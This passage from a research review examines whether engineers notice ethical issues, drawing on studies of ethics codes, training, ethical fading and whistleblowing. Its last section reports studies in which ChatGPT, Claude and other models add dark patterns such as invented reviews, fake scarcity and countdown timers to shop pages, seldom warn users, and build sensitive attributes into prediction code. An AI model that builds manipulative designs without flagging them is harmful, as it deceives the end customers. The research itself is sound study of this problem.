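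The observed difference on that vignette was 5 points in the wrong direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 13-point decrease to a 23-point increase. A code that persuaded one developer in ten to refuse would be worth having, and this result doesn't rule out an effect of that size. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 390 people in each group. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results. They could also have gained some power from the existing sample by adding up each participant's ethical choices across all 11 vignettes, since separate tests can easily miss a small effect that is present in every vignette.

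Some vignettes left little room for the code of ethics to improve people's answers. In the one about the deadline, 59 of the 63 students and 88 of the 105 professionals said they would stay late.

Even a much larger version of the experiment would not show whether a code helps people notice ethical issues. Each vignette describes the dilemma and supplies two possible actions, so participants only have to choose between them. In Rest's terms, this tests judgment and perhaps motivation. The experiment also measures what people say they would do, which can differ from what they do when a manager is waiting for an answer.

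A code might be more useful at the earlier stage, as a list of things to look for. The Eindhoven participants could usually see that their consent screens broke the law once they had a checklist. A direct test would be to give engineers a task like Boyd's jewelry project, give a random half of them the ACM code as well, and count the issues each group mentions during the work. Nobody appears to have run such a test with developers, or to have repeated the original experiment with a larger group.

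### Other studies of codes

The experiment was modeled on *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (Cleek and Leonard, 1998), which gave 150 business students a questionnaire with seven ethical scenarios and concluded that corporate codes did not influence their decisions. These scenarios also described the problem to the participants, so neither study tested whether people would notice it themselves.

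McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect. The six include a laboratory experiment from 1979 and *The Influence of Collegiate and Corporate Codes of Conduct on Ethics-Related Behavior* (1996), for which McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield surveyed alumni of colleges with and without an honor code to find out whether college or employer codes were related to unethical behavior at work.

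Surveys like this one can include codes that people have worked under for years, which is more realistic than having them read a page before a questionnaire. But companies that adopt a code may already care more about ethics and may attract employees who do too. *The effects of ethical codes on ethical perceptions of actions toward stakeholders* reports that business professionals at firms with a code were significantly less accepting of questionable behavior toward most groups affected by the firm. Here too, the firms might have hired people who already held those attitudes.

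The closest earlier study in computing is Susan Harrington's, from 1996. According to McNamara and colleagues, she found that codes had little effect on whether information systems employees would misuse computers, for instance by writing viruses or sabotaging a competitor's security. A tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. But hardly anyone needs a code to see that sabotage is wrong, so her result is weak evidence about less obvious issues, such as an unrepresentative dataset.

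*Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001) distinguishes between company codes and professional codes. Employees of companies with a code perceived less wrongdoing but were no more inclined to report the wrongdoing they saw. Professional codes, the category the ACM code belongs to, made no difference to how much wrongdoing employees perceived or how inclined they were to report it.

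Perceived wrongdoing is a poor measure of whether a code works because, like designers' reports of their own dark patterns, it leaves out whatever people fail to notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that employees of a company without a code notice 3 of 10 incidents. If a code halves the number of incidents and doubles the share that employees notice, they will notice 3 of 5. A survey would show no difference, even though employees behaved better and noticed more of the incidents that remained. Conversely, a code that only reassured employees could reduce the wrongdoing they perceive without preventing any.

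### A reminder about biased data

Unlike a code for a whole profession, a manager's warning to an engineer can address one particular problem. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested such a warning in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Around 80 percent were in a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the researchers hired the rest as freelancers.

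The engineers built models to predict how well people would do on a math test, using the kind of personal information found in a job application. They applied the models to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The researchers had these people's real test scores, so they could measure the models' errors. They also had the models evaluate pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

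They randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- One group received training data that represented the population.
- The control group received skewed data. In their advance registration of the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe this as a "dataset of convenience" with a realistic selection bias against women.
- A third group received the skewed data and a short, non-technical reminder that bias was possible.
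- A fourth group received the skewed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

The reminder made the predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. Apart from errors that no model could avoid, the average squared error of a set of predictions has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the predictions are off on average, and variance is how widely they scatter around that average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a woman would score 280 on the test and that two engineers' models predict 250 and 290. The average prediction is 270, so the bias is −10, the variance is 400 and the average squared error is 500. If a reminder makes both engineers work more carefully, their models might predict 265 and 275. The average squared error would fall to 125, and a company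 that looked only at accuracy would think the reminder had solved the problem, even though the models would still underestimate her score by 10 points on average.

Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most engineers didn't follow it, and their models turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The engineers who understood the paper may have been more skilled to begin with, so giving everyone a clearer paper would not necessarily produce the same improvement.

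Better data helped most. Cowgill and colleagues attribute most of the bias in the predictions to the skewed training data. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from engineers spending more hours on their models and responding more strongly to incentives.

Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether women, members of minorities and people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias would produce less biased models, and found no evidence that they did. However, errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially among men, so averaging the predictions of a man's model and a woman's model gave better results than averaging those of two men's models.

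The researchers evaluated the finished models but did not record whether engineers in the control group noticed that their data was skewed. Engineers in the two groups with a reminder didn't have to notice it by themselves. An engineer could also improve the model without considering fairness, because bonuses and grades depended on accuracy for a representative population. The reminder changed the models, but it is unknown whether it made anyone more alert to bias in their next project.

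Boyd's datasheet and the security instruction in the password studies were also cues for particular tasks. The instruction had a much clearer effect than Cowgill's reminder, partly because it was an order from the client and partly because it was easier to follow. Hashing a password takes a few lines of code, while correcting a skewed sample requires statistical knowledge that many engineers lack.

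### Tools that suggest possible harms

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) studied people who build AI applications by writing prompts for a language model. They first interviewed ten Google employees about how they worked. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms while writing a prompt, compared with three of the four who had such expertise. The sample is tiny (the 95 percent confidence interval for zero out of six runs from 0 to 39 percent), and the answers are self-reports. But the answers describe what people do when nobody is asking them about harms, and the employees had little reason to understate how often they considered them.

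The researchers then built Farsight, a tool that works inside the program where people write their prompts. It reads the prompt and shows a warning symbol. A sidebar lists news articles about related AI incidents, and possible uses and harms that a language model has generated. Users can also open a tree diagram that connects uses, the people affected and harms, and edit it or add branches. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, has only the symbol and the sidebar.

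To test it, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 people at Google, half of them software engineers. Each session included three tasks:

1. Participants spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an AI email summarizer might cause, without help.
2. They worked on a prompt for a program that detects toxic comments, then listed its possible harms with the help of Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide. The guide combined a worksheet from Microsoft with a list of 20 categories of harm.
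3. They listed harms that an article summarizer might cause, again without help.

The difference between the first and third tasks shows what people carried over once the tool was gone. The researchers had randomly assigned 14 participants to each tool:

| Tool in the second task | Average change in harms listed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
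| Written guide | −0.14 | No |

Fatigue may partly explain the written guide's poor result. Three participants listed fewer harms after using it, and Wang and colleagues suspect it had tired them out. Participants who used the guide did change how they looked for harms. At first, most people in all three groups started from ways the AI could fail, such as writing a wrong summary. After using any of the tools, more of them started from who would use the application and for what. One Farsight user described "thinking more about people who were actually using the product".

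Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which tool the participant had used. The average ratings did not change significantly after participants used any of the tools. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that people found more harms of about the same quality. But the raters agreed only slightly with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Such noisy ratings could easily hide a decline in quality, for instance if people added far-fetched harms to the end of their lists.

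The study provides evidence that a tool can help people notice harms when prompted, since participants were asked to think of as many as possible. It can't show that they would think about harms on their own. The third task came in the same session, when the examples were still fresh, and involved an application much like the one in the first. A follow-up could record what participants write about a new project a month later, without mentioning harms to them.

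If Farsight were a permanent part of people's software, though, it would not need to change their habits, because the warning symbol would appear whether or not they had thought about harms. But they might learn to ignore it, as they do with other warnings, and a session of an hour or so is too short to show whether they would.

### Ethics training

Courses, unlike tools and reminders, are supposed to affect what people do years later. The best evidence that they do comes from *Learning to prioritize the public good* (Cech and Finelli, 2024), which surveyed a representative sample of practicing engineers in the United States. Engineers who had learned about their responsibility for public welfare in engineering classes were more likely to have noticed ethical issues in their workplace and to have acted on a concern. Training at work, in professional societies or in other parts of college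 made comparatively little difference. Nearly a third of the engineers had never received any training in this responsibility.

In The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Cech reports that among more than 500 engineers, those with formal training were 30 percent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52 percent more likely to have taken action. These are relative differences. For example, if 40 percent of the untrained engineers had noticed an issue, 52 percent of the trained ones would have.

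Part of the difference in action simply follows from the difference in noticing:

share who act = share who notice × share of those who then act

If the figures for noticing (1.30) and acting (1.52) both compare shares of all engineers, then among engineers who noticed an issue, those with training were about 17 percent more likely to act on it (1.52 ÷ 1.30 = 1.17). Most of the association between training and action would then be due to trained engineers noticing issues more often.

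The survey can't establish that the classes caused either difference. Students who care about public welfare may choose programs or electives that cover it, and would probably have been more alert anyway. A class also teaches people what counts as an ethical issue. Two engineers might both remember a manager playing down a safety test, but only the one who took the class might report it as an ethical issue in a survey. That is arguably a real improvement in recognition, but it means the survey can't show whether the classes helped engineers notice more problems or just call more of them ethical. The answers also don't show what share of ethical issues engineers notice, because the total number of issues is unknown.

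Finelli, Goldenkoff and Davis (2022), in *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, presented 120 employed engineers with one of four randomly assigned dilemmas. Those who had received training as undergraduates felt better prepared. They were also less likely to dismiss the dilemma as irrelevant to their work, to feel uncomfortable reporting it or to expect colleagues to respect them less for doing so. The engineers were shown the issue, so the study concerns their judgment and willingness to speak up rather than whether they would notice it. The researchers did not randomly assign the training, so here too it may not have caused the differences.

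In *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*, Cech and Finelli (2025) also designed their own course and tried it with 16 students at the University of Michigan. The class met for two hours a week over seven weeks. Students compared companies' ethics statements with the code of a professional society, planned how to report wrongdoing in several example cases and wrote an opinion piece about a technology that worried them. They filled in the same survey on the first and last day.

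After the course, students were significantly more likely to say that they worried about how technological progress affects Americans' privacy and security. One wrote that they had learned about "things I never thought about before". The study had 16 volunteers and no control group, so these changes could partly reflect what students thought their teachers wanted to hear. The survey also asked about attitudes and did not test what students would notice in a design. Giving students a design task with a planted privacy issue before and after the course would show whether they had become better at finding such issues.

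Practitioners who missed such a class mostly have to teach themselves. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who develop training for them. Few participants had learned about ethics in their computer science courses, and most had picked up what they knew on the job, from colleagues, research papers and social media. In an earlier review that the paper cites, only 12 percent of nearly 200 university courses on AI and machine learning listed any ethics-related topic on the syllabus.

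Company training tends to focus on metrics, toolkits and internal procedures, which some of the interviewees criticized. This focus may explain why Cech and Finelli found so little benefit from training at work, because an engineer who has learned how to fill in a fairness review still has to realize that a project needs one. Weaver (2026), who interviewed working data scientists for her doctoral thesis, *Beyond technical fixes*, argues that their education should cover power and social justice as well as compliance and individual responsibility. No one has yet tested whether this broader education would help them notice more ethical issues in their own projects.

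Self-directed learning has a similar limitation, because people have to know what to look for. An educator interviewed by Madaio and colleagues said that a new employee might search the company's internal site for training and find nothing, because they did not know the company called the subject "responsible AI".

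## Why issues go unseen or unspoken at work

Courses, reminders and tools that point out possible harms are most useful to practitioners who would otherwise overlook an ethical issue. Someone who has noticed an issue and kept quiet needs something else, such as a manager who listens or enough savings to quit. Suppose ten people build an app that sells its users' locations, and one objects. The other nine may never have thought about the users, or they may all have worried and decided that objecting was useless or risky. The emails, meeting notes and finished app could look the same either way.

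Most workplace evidence has this ambiguity. Seeing an issue also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Three of the American designers who agreed that their screens contained dark patterns would still have kept them.

### Ethical fading

One explanation for not seeing an issue is ethical fading, in which the moral side of a decision drops out of people's view while they are making it. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, describe this as a kind of self-deception and name four things that make it easier. Hypothetical examples from software might be:

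- Euphemisms: a team that hides the "Cancel" button calls this improving retention.
- A slippery slope: an app stores locations for a day, then a month, then forever, and no single step seems like a big change.
- Errors about causes: a developer blames a leak on the hacker and overlooks the missing encryption.
- A view limited to oneself: a programmer with a deadline thinks about the deadline and not about the people in the database.

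*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) divides a negotiation into three phases. Beforehand, people predict that they will act on their values. During the negotiation, they ask what makes sense for them at that moment. Afterwards, they remember their behavior as closer to their values than it was. If developers do the same, this might help explain why so many freelancers in the password study described their own habits too favorably.

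In the op-ed *Stumbling into bad behavior*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe an experiment in which only some participants faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement. Those who faced the fine cheated more. The fine led them to treat the choice as financial, while the others saw it as ethical. A company that charges teams a small penalty for privacy violations might get the same result.

Other experiments are harder to interpret. Negotiators who could win $100 were more likely to misrepresent information than those who could win $1. Rees and colleagues think the larger sum may have made the ethics fade, but the negotiators may also have lied knowingly because they had more to gain. In another result, negotiators who stood to lose something were more likely to lie than those who stood to gain, but only when they had to hurry. This fits fading better, since people who lie on purpose would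 presumably also do so with more time. None of these experiments involved building software, and Rees and colleagues mostly infer fading from what people did rather than measuring what they were thinking.

### Treating a task as purely technical

Engineers may also learn to leave ethics out of their work. In an interview with the National Society of Professional Engineers, the sociologist Erin Cech described the belief, which she calls depoliticization, that engineers can and should keep cultural and political issues separate from technical work. An engineer who believes this could review a collection of face images and check only whether they are sharp enough.

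*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) followed 245 engineering students at four universities in Massachusetts. In their first year, the students rated how important understanding the consequences of technology was to a successful career at 4.39 out of 5, on average. By the third year, this rating had fallen to 3.94. Their rating of professional and ethical responsibilities fell only slightly, from 4.31 to 4.19. They also thought their programs attached more importance to foundations in math and science (3.76 out of 4 in the third year) than to ethical and social issues (2.95).

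In a later article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech argued that students' interest in public welfare may decline during their studies. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, repeated part of that analysis with students who started at four other universities in 2015. Both groups rated how important it was to them to help others, improve society, promote racial understanding and take part in their communities. The average scores, out of 4, were:

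| Students | First year | Final year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts universities (326) | 2.94 | 2.74 | −0.20 |
| Four other universities (278) | 2.97 | 2.95 | −0.02 |

The second group showed no significant change. The two changes differ by 0.18 points, and a rough calculation from the standard errors gives p = 0.02, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The groups attended different universities in different years, and Howland and colleagues suggest that the 2016 election and national debates about race may have influenced the later group. Over time, those students also disagreed more that users alone are responsible for risky uses of new technologies. But in all three surveys they ranked social considerations last among seven aspects of engineering work, with health and safety first and ethics third.

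Engineering education may therefore weaken concern for the public in some places but not everywhere. These scores also measure only attitudes, and a student who considers helping others essential can still spend a day cropping photographs without wondering whether the people in them agreed to it.

### Someone else's part of the system

Software engineers divide large programs into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. A company can combine one group's translation model with another group's speech recognizer without meeting either group. This saves a lot of work, but it also makes it easy for engineers to treat harm as the responsibility of whoever builds the next part.

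Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone outside their team should deal with it. One had developed a general method for improving models. When the interviewer asked whether any use of it would concern him, he could think only of ways to abuse machine learning in general. Another built demonstrations of machine translation and knew that translations can be biased. He expected the next engineer to know this too, and considered the client ultimately responsible. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), even respondents who were committed to preventing harm left the main responsibility to users.

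The translation engineer saw an issue and passed it on, while the first engineer may never have thought of a specific harm. Both would probably leave the same box empty on an ethics form. Passing an issue on can be reasonable, because the client often knows more about how people will use the system. But the client may assume that the supplier has tested for bias, and then nobody tests for it.

Seeing the data directly can make a harm harder to ignore. A client asked one engineer's team to analyze videos of garment workers and called the project "object tracking". She watched the videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the system might report someone on a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus point out that she may have been the only person who looked at the videos. The client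 may have concluded only that the team was slow.

Widder and Nafus asked engineers directly about responsibility for harms, so their interviews can't show how often the engineers think about harms unprompted. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists four common barriers to responsible AI: modularity, a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organizational culture. Lack of power and an unsupportive culture mainly hold back people who have already noticed an issue.

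### What engineers do with a concern

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as ethical. The researchers advertised the survey on Twitter, the Stack Overflow blog, programming forums and channels about software ethics, and at a developer meetup. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 respondents. Respondents had an average of 17 years of coding experience.

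The most common concerns were military uses (17 respondents), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three respondents raised inequality. One engineer's company collected customers' locations although its product did not use them. Another engineer had worked on an interface that falsely told shoppers an item was almost sold out.

Concerns also differed in how much of the employer's business they called into question:

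| Subject of the concern | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Faulty data in a simulation of crane safety | The company investigated and found the error |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could deny people flood insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit |
| A product | A model to find people likely to take on debt they can't afford | The engineer left and thought this had probably ended the project |
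| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising the concern |

The same engineer reported the problems with the crane simulation and the flood insurance. The engineer was alert both times, but high-profile crane accidents had made everyone nervous in the first case, and the client did not care in the second.

Some engineers presented an ethical concern as a business matter. A machine-learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces could be biased or lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and they switched to the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. Others resisted quietly. One respondent was supposed to build a tool to get around spam filters and deliberately built a poor one, and another only pretended to finish a task. In these cases, colleagues would have seen a staffing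 problem or weak code, not an ethical concern.

Engineers also asked for other projects, turned down jobs, threatened to quit or resigned. A developer of hospital software refused to endanger patients with a rushed update and told a manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Some resignations probably ended a project, while others only led the company to hire a replacement.

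Money often kept people from acting. Respondents found it harder to object if they had families to support, and easier if they had savings or parents who could help. Workers on American H-1B visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and can't find another quickly. Hostile managers discouraged some engineers from speaking up, but a friendly boss could also make speaking up harder, presumably because an objection felt like a personal attack. One engineer was so distressed by an assignment that he threw up in the parking lot before work.

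Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need the power to resolve issues as well as help identifying them. The cases support this, since even experienced and well-paid engineers often failed to change anything. But the cases can't show that failing to notice issues is a smaller problem than lacking the power to resolve them, because people who had never noticed an issue had nothing to report. The researchers also say that a sample of volunteers can't show how common any concern is.

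### How many workers say they have seen harm

In March 2019, the polling company Ipsos Mori surveyed over 1,000 technology professionals for the British think tank Doteveryone, according to the think tank's *Industry attitudes to responsible technology*. Doteveryone's *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things* reports that 28 percent had experienced decisions about a technology that they felt could harm people or society. Of those, 18 percent left their job as a result, or about 5 percent of all respondents (0.28 × 0.18).

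Some of the other 72 percent worked on harmless products and some missed a problem, but how many did each is unknown. Respondents may not have had much opportunity to look for problems. FStech's *Tech staff quit over fear of social consequences* reports that they ranked anticipating the consequences for society as the lowest priority in their work, and that 63 percent wanted more opportunities to assess the effects of their products.

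In 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, surveyed 1,304 IT professionals. According to Tech Monitor, 19 percent had encountered ethical challenges in the past year while deploying high-stakes technology, and many IT professionals felt their organizations did not support them when they raised such problems. BCS's *Living with AI and emerging technologies* adds that 12 percent were not sure whether they had faced an ethical challenge, perhaps because they were unclear about what counts as one. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports that engineers know the risks, and that the main obstacle is a workplace culture that prevents them from acting.

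Stack Overflow's 2018 survey of more than 100,000 developers included hypothetical questions about ethics. *2018 developer survey results live* (2018) reports that 59 percent would refuse to write unethical code, 37 percent did not commit themselves either way, and only a tiny fraction said they would write it. Only about 5 percent said they would definitely not report an ethical problem with code. However, Fudzilla's *Developers leave moral choices to management* reports that 58 percent held upper management mainly responsible for unethical code, 23 percent the person who had the idea, and 20 percent the developer who wrote it.

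These answers are weak evidence of whether developers notice ethical issues, because the question describes the code as unethical. In the ACM code experiment, where the vignette only described the task, 40 percent of professionals would have built software that cheats on an emissions test. The samples were different, but a task is presumably easier to refuse when someone else has already labeled it unethical.

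### How much authority developers have

Between February and October 2022, 40 developers of AI and data science systems in several countries gave interviews about the ethics of their work. The interviewer asked most of them whether they could pause a project or withdraw part of a system to investigate a possible harm, and whether all developers in their role should be able to:

| Answer | Can do this | Should be able to |
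|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17 | 16 |
| Only by alerting a manager | 13 | 18 |
| No | 7 | 1 |
| Not asked | 3 | 5 |

Of the 37 who answered the first question, 30 could at least alert a manager. The engineer who objected to the insurance feature could do that too, but his manager threatened to fire him. The 40 developers were describing their authority in general, and some may never have used it against a client's wishes.

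In other ways, these developers had more influence than they realized. They chose which data to keep, which model to use and what it should optimize. One described balancing a measure of fairness against a measure of safety. The researchers call this "veiled agency" because developers make ethical decisions as part of technical ones, often without seeing them as ethical. Seventeen of the 40 considered their occupation neither ethical nor unethical, and many regarded algorithms as neutral tools that become good or bad only through use.

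The developers also trusted their own good intentions and those of most colleagues. But employers hire them for technical skill and reward them for things like publications or getting a product to market quickly. One developer said that without an incentive from the employer, taking time to consider ethics would be "holding me back".

### Ethical deliberation in technical language

A developer who balances fairness against safety may know exactly what is at stake and simply not call it ethics. Barocas and Boyd (2017), in *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, argue that data scientists deliberate about ethics all the time, in technical language that outsiders do not recognize. (This is Danah Boyd, a different researcher from the Boyd who ran the jewelry experiment.)

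Data scientists ask whether a dataset covers everyone it should, how many errors are acceptable, and whether a model that people can understand is worth some loss of accuracy. But when interviewers bring up "ethics", many say it is not their area. One interviewee could not decide whether to include people's gender in a model, because including it would let him test for bias but leaving it out would let him say that gender had played no part. An outsider who saw only the finished model would not know he had thought about this.

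Barocas and Boyd also point out that critics can mistake a disagreement about values for carelessness. A group working with the news organization ProPublica examined a tool that estimates whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool mislabeled black people as high risk twice as often as white people. The company that made the tool replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

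Both statements can be true. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk. In each group, 80 percent of the people labelled high risk reoffend, and the tool identifies 80 percent of all reoffenders. It wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (20 percent) and 4 of the 80 in the second (5 percent). No tool can make all three percentages equal across the groups unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. A developer who leaves one of them unequal may therefore have considered the disparity carefully.

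Barocas and Boyd base their argument on interviews but give no figures for how many data scientists think this way or which issues they miss. They concede that few people are well prepared for the full range of ethical issues in data science and that the informal networks data scientists rely on for advice are incomplete.

In the jewelry experiment, engineers mentioned the unrepresentative photographs far more often than the shoppers' privacy. This may be because unrepresentative photographs would also make the detector less accurate. Hidden cameras don't affect a model's accuracy, so an engineer can do excellent technical work without ever thinking about them. The difference may also reflect how much publicity each issue has received.

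### What a study would have to record

Researchers could test whether practitioners overlook ethical issues or consider them in technical terms by planting some issues that reduce a model's accuracy and others that do not. They could also keep the technical problem the same and vary who is affected, for example by giving half the participants incomplete records of hospital patients and the other half equally incomplete records of water pumps. Data scientists who are thinking about the patients should take more care with the gaps in the hospital records, even if they never mention ethics, while those who are only following a routine would treat both datasets alike.

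The researchers would also need to record what participants think during the work as well as what they tell the client. Each explanation predicts a different pattern for the hospital data:

| Explanation | Thoughts during the work | Report to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the issue | Fill the gaps or delete the rows | No mention of patients |
| Saw it and kept quiet | Some patients may get worse care | No mention of patients |
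| Considered it in technical terms | The model may miss patients who rarely visit | A recommendation to test the model on them |

Scorers would have to include working data scientists, who could recognize a concern about patients in a remark about missing values. The scorers would also need a rule for scoring remarks that could be purely technical. A funnel interview afterwards could identify participants who had considered an issue and found it acceptable.

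To measure the effect of fear, researchers could have the client tell a random half of the participants that it welcomes concerns and the other half that it won't accept any delay. If both halves thought of the same concerns but the second half raised fewer of them, the pressure would have kept people from speaking up but not from noticing the issue. If the second half also thought of fewer concerns, that would be evidence of ethical fading. The hardest part would be recording thoughts in a realistic setting. Researchers can hire freelancers for what seems to be an ordinary job, as in the password study, but a freelancer who has to think aloud for a recording will know that someone is listening.

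## Whether AI assistants repeat the omissions of these professions

Practitioners now hand much of this work to AI assistants, which were trained on code, web pages and analyses people made. If those people often left out security, privacy or fairness, the assistants may leave them out too. Researchers can study such omissions on a larger scale in assistants than in people, because they can run one task hundreds of times and change a single sentence of the instructions. They usually judge an assistant by its finished product and any warnings that come with it.

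### Online shops built with ChatGPT

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked people to build a web page for a fictional shoe shop with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. Half made a product catalog and half made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Participants then asked ChatGPT twice to make the page more successful, for example by getting more people to subscribe. The researchers wanted the design ideas to come from ChatGPT, so they rejected submissions in which participants mentioned specific elements such as buttons or colors, or used words like "force". They kept 20 of the 50 submissions.

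Six of the 20 pages contained a dark pattern in their first version, and all 20 did in their final version. The final pages had five dark patterns on average and as many as nine. On some pages, ChatGPT invented customer reviews, claimed that stock was running low or added a countdown timer.

Some of the labels are debatable. The researchers counted discounts, the most common pattern with 18 instances, and also placing the shop's own shoe first. A real shop can do both honestly, and nobody could check whether this shop's offers were genuine because it didn't exist. Invented reviews are much harder to defend than either practice.

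According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 gave no warnings, but the full results include one weak disclaimer. ChatGPT suggested pre-ticking the newsletter box and added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". In three other chats it gave a faint hint, such as advice to replace the review text with real customer feedback "if available". The other 16 participants received no such remarks. Even if all four remarks count as warnings, the rate is 20 percent (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 42 percent, Wilson's method). ChatGPT also openly described how the designs worked, and in one reply listed "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof".

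Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the result. When the researchers asked directly about the morality of the design, four participants objected to fake reviews or to pressure on customers. A fifth mentioned the fake reviews but still rated the page positively. The share who noticed a problem when prompted is close to the share of designers in the study by Ye and colleagues who recognized a dark pattern in their own screens.

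Krauß and colleagues also entered five participants' prompts into two other models from 2024. The final pages from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two to six dark patterns each. Those from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had zero to two, partly because Gemini sometimes suggested changes without making them. Claude gave the only clear warning in the study, advising the user to consider the law and ethics just after it had built what it called "several aggressive tactics" to gain subscribers.

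ChatGPT received a business goal and revised each page twice between the first and final versions, so the study can't show how many of the dark patterns were due to the goal.

### More than a thousand shop components

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, varied only the goal of the task. They had four models from late 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) generate 15 components of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for canceling a membership. Each model generated every component six times under each of three instructions, which gave 1,080 components. A second study added 216, bringing the total to 1,296.

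The researchers used the 2024 version of Gray's taxonomy, which divides five broad strategies into 25 intermediate and 35 specific patterns. Four annotators with a background in interaction design labeled the components. A pattern counted only if at least two of them found it in the same component, and their agreement was good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82).

The researchers also had each model generate an explanation of its design, including the reasons for the colors and layout, what would make the component appear and what users could do with it. For example, a sign-up form without a close button forces people to register if it pops up when they put something in their cart, even though the form looks harmless by itself.

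These explanations make some labels more informative and others less certain. The components were static code, so when a model described a pop-up, it had planned the pop-up but not built it. Asking a model for reasons may also lead it to say that an ordinary red button was meant to persuade. Of the 1,061 dark patterns the annotators found, 226 involved colors meant to encourage an action, a practice some of the American designers would have defended.

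In the first study, 603 of the 1,080 components (55.8%) had at least one dark pattern. This figure depends heavily on which components the researchers chose. All 72 banners advertising deals had one, as did 96% of membership sign-up forms, compared with 6% of search panels.

The table shows how the instructions changed the results:

| Instruction | Components with a dark pattern |
|---|---|
| **First study (four models, 360 components each)** | |
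| No stated interest | 52.5% |
| Usability goals, such as clear feedback | 46.7% |
| Business goals, such as maximizing sales | 68.3% |
| **Second study (two models, 72 components each)** | |
| No stated interest | 54.2% |
| Usability goals | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns | 48.6% |
| Avoid six kinds of deception, with definitions | 45.8% |
| Respect human values, such as privacy and autonomy | 38.9% |

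For the first two rows of the second study, the researchers reused results from the first study for the same models and components.

Business goals significantly increased the share of components with a dark pattern, by 15.8 percentage points (statistically significant). The prompt about human values reduced it by 15.3 points, but the differences between the five prompts in the second study could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The 95 percent confidence interval for the human-values prompt compared with no stated interest runs from a 31-point decrease to a 1-point increase. The measured reduction is probably somewhat too large because this prompt was the best of several.

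The entire improvement came from Gemini, whose affected components fell from 22 of 36 to 11. DeepSeek had 17 affected components both times. A sentence that helps with one assistant may therefore not help with another.

### Sensitive attributes in prediction code

Data scientists who build a prediction model have to choose which attributes it will use. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) tested how language models make this choice in tasks such as scoring loan applicants, predicting whether defendants will reoffend and assessing employees. They gave each model a list of attributes and told it that it could use any of them. The lists included sensitive attributes, such as race, sex and age, and three useless ones: an ID number, a favorite color and a favorite prime number.

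The researchers requested two types of code. One was a machine-learning pipeline, which trains a model on data. The other was a set of explicit rules, such as granting the loan to an applicant with a certain income and savings. They tested ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025: Gemma 3 27B, CodeGemma 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, DeepSeek Coder 33B, GPT-5 Mini and four versions of Qwen.

On average, a given sensitive attribute appeared in 87.7 percent of the pipelines and 59.2 percent of the explicit rules, according to the abstract of the paper's April 2026 version. The results section gives 88.3 and 58.7 percent, a negligible difference that may be because some of the paper's totals cover nine models and others ten.

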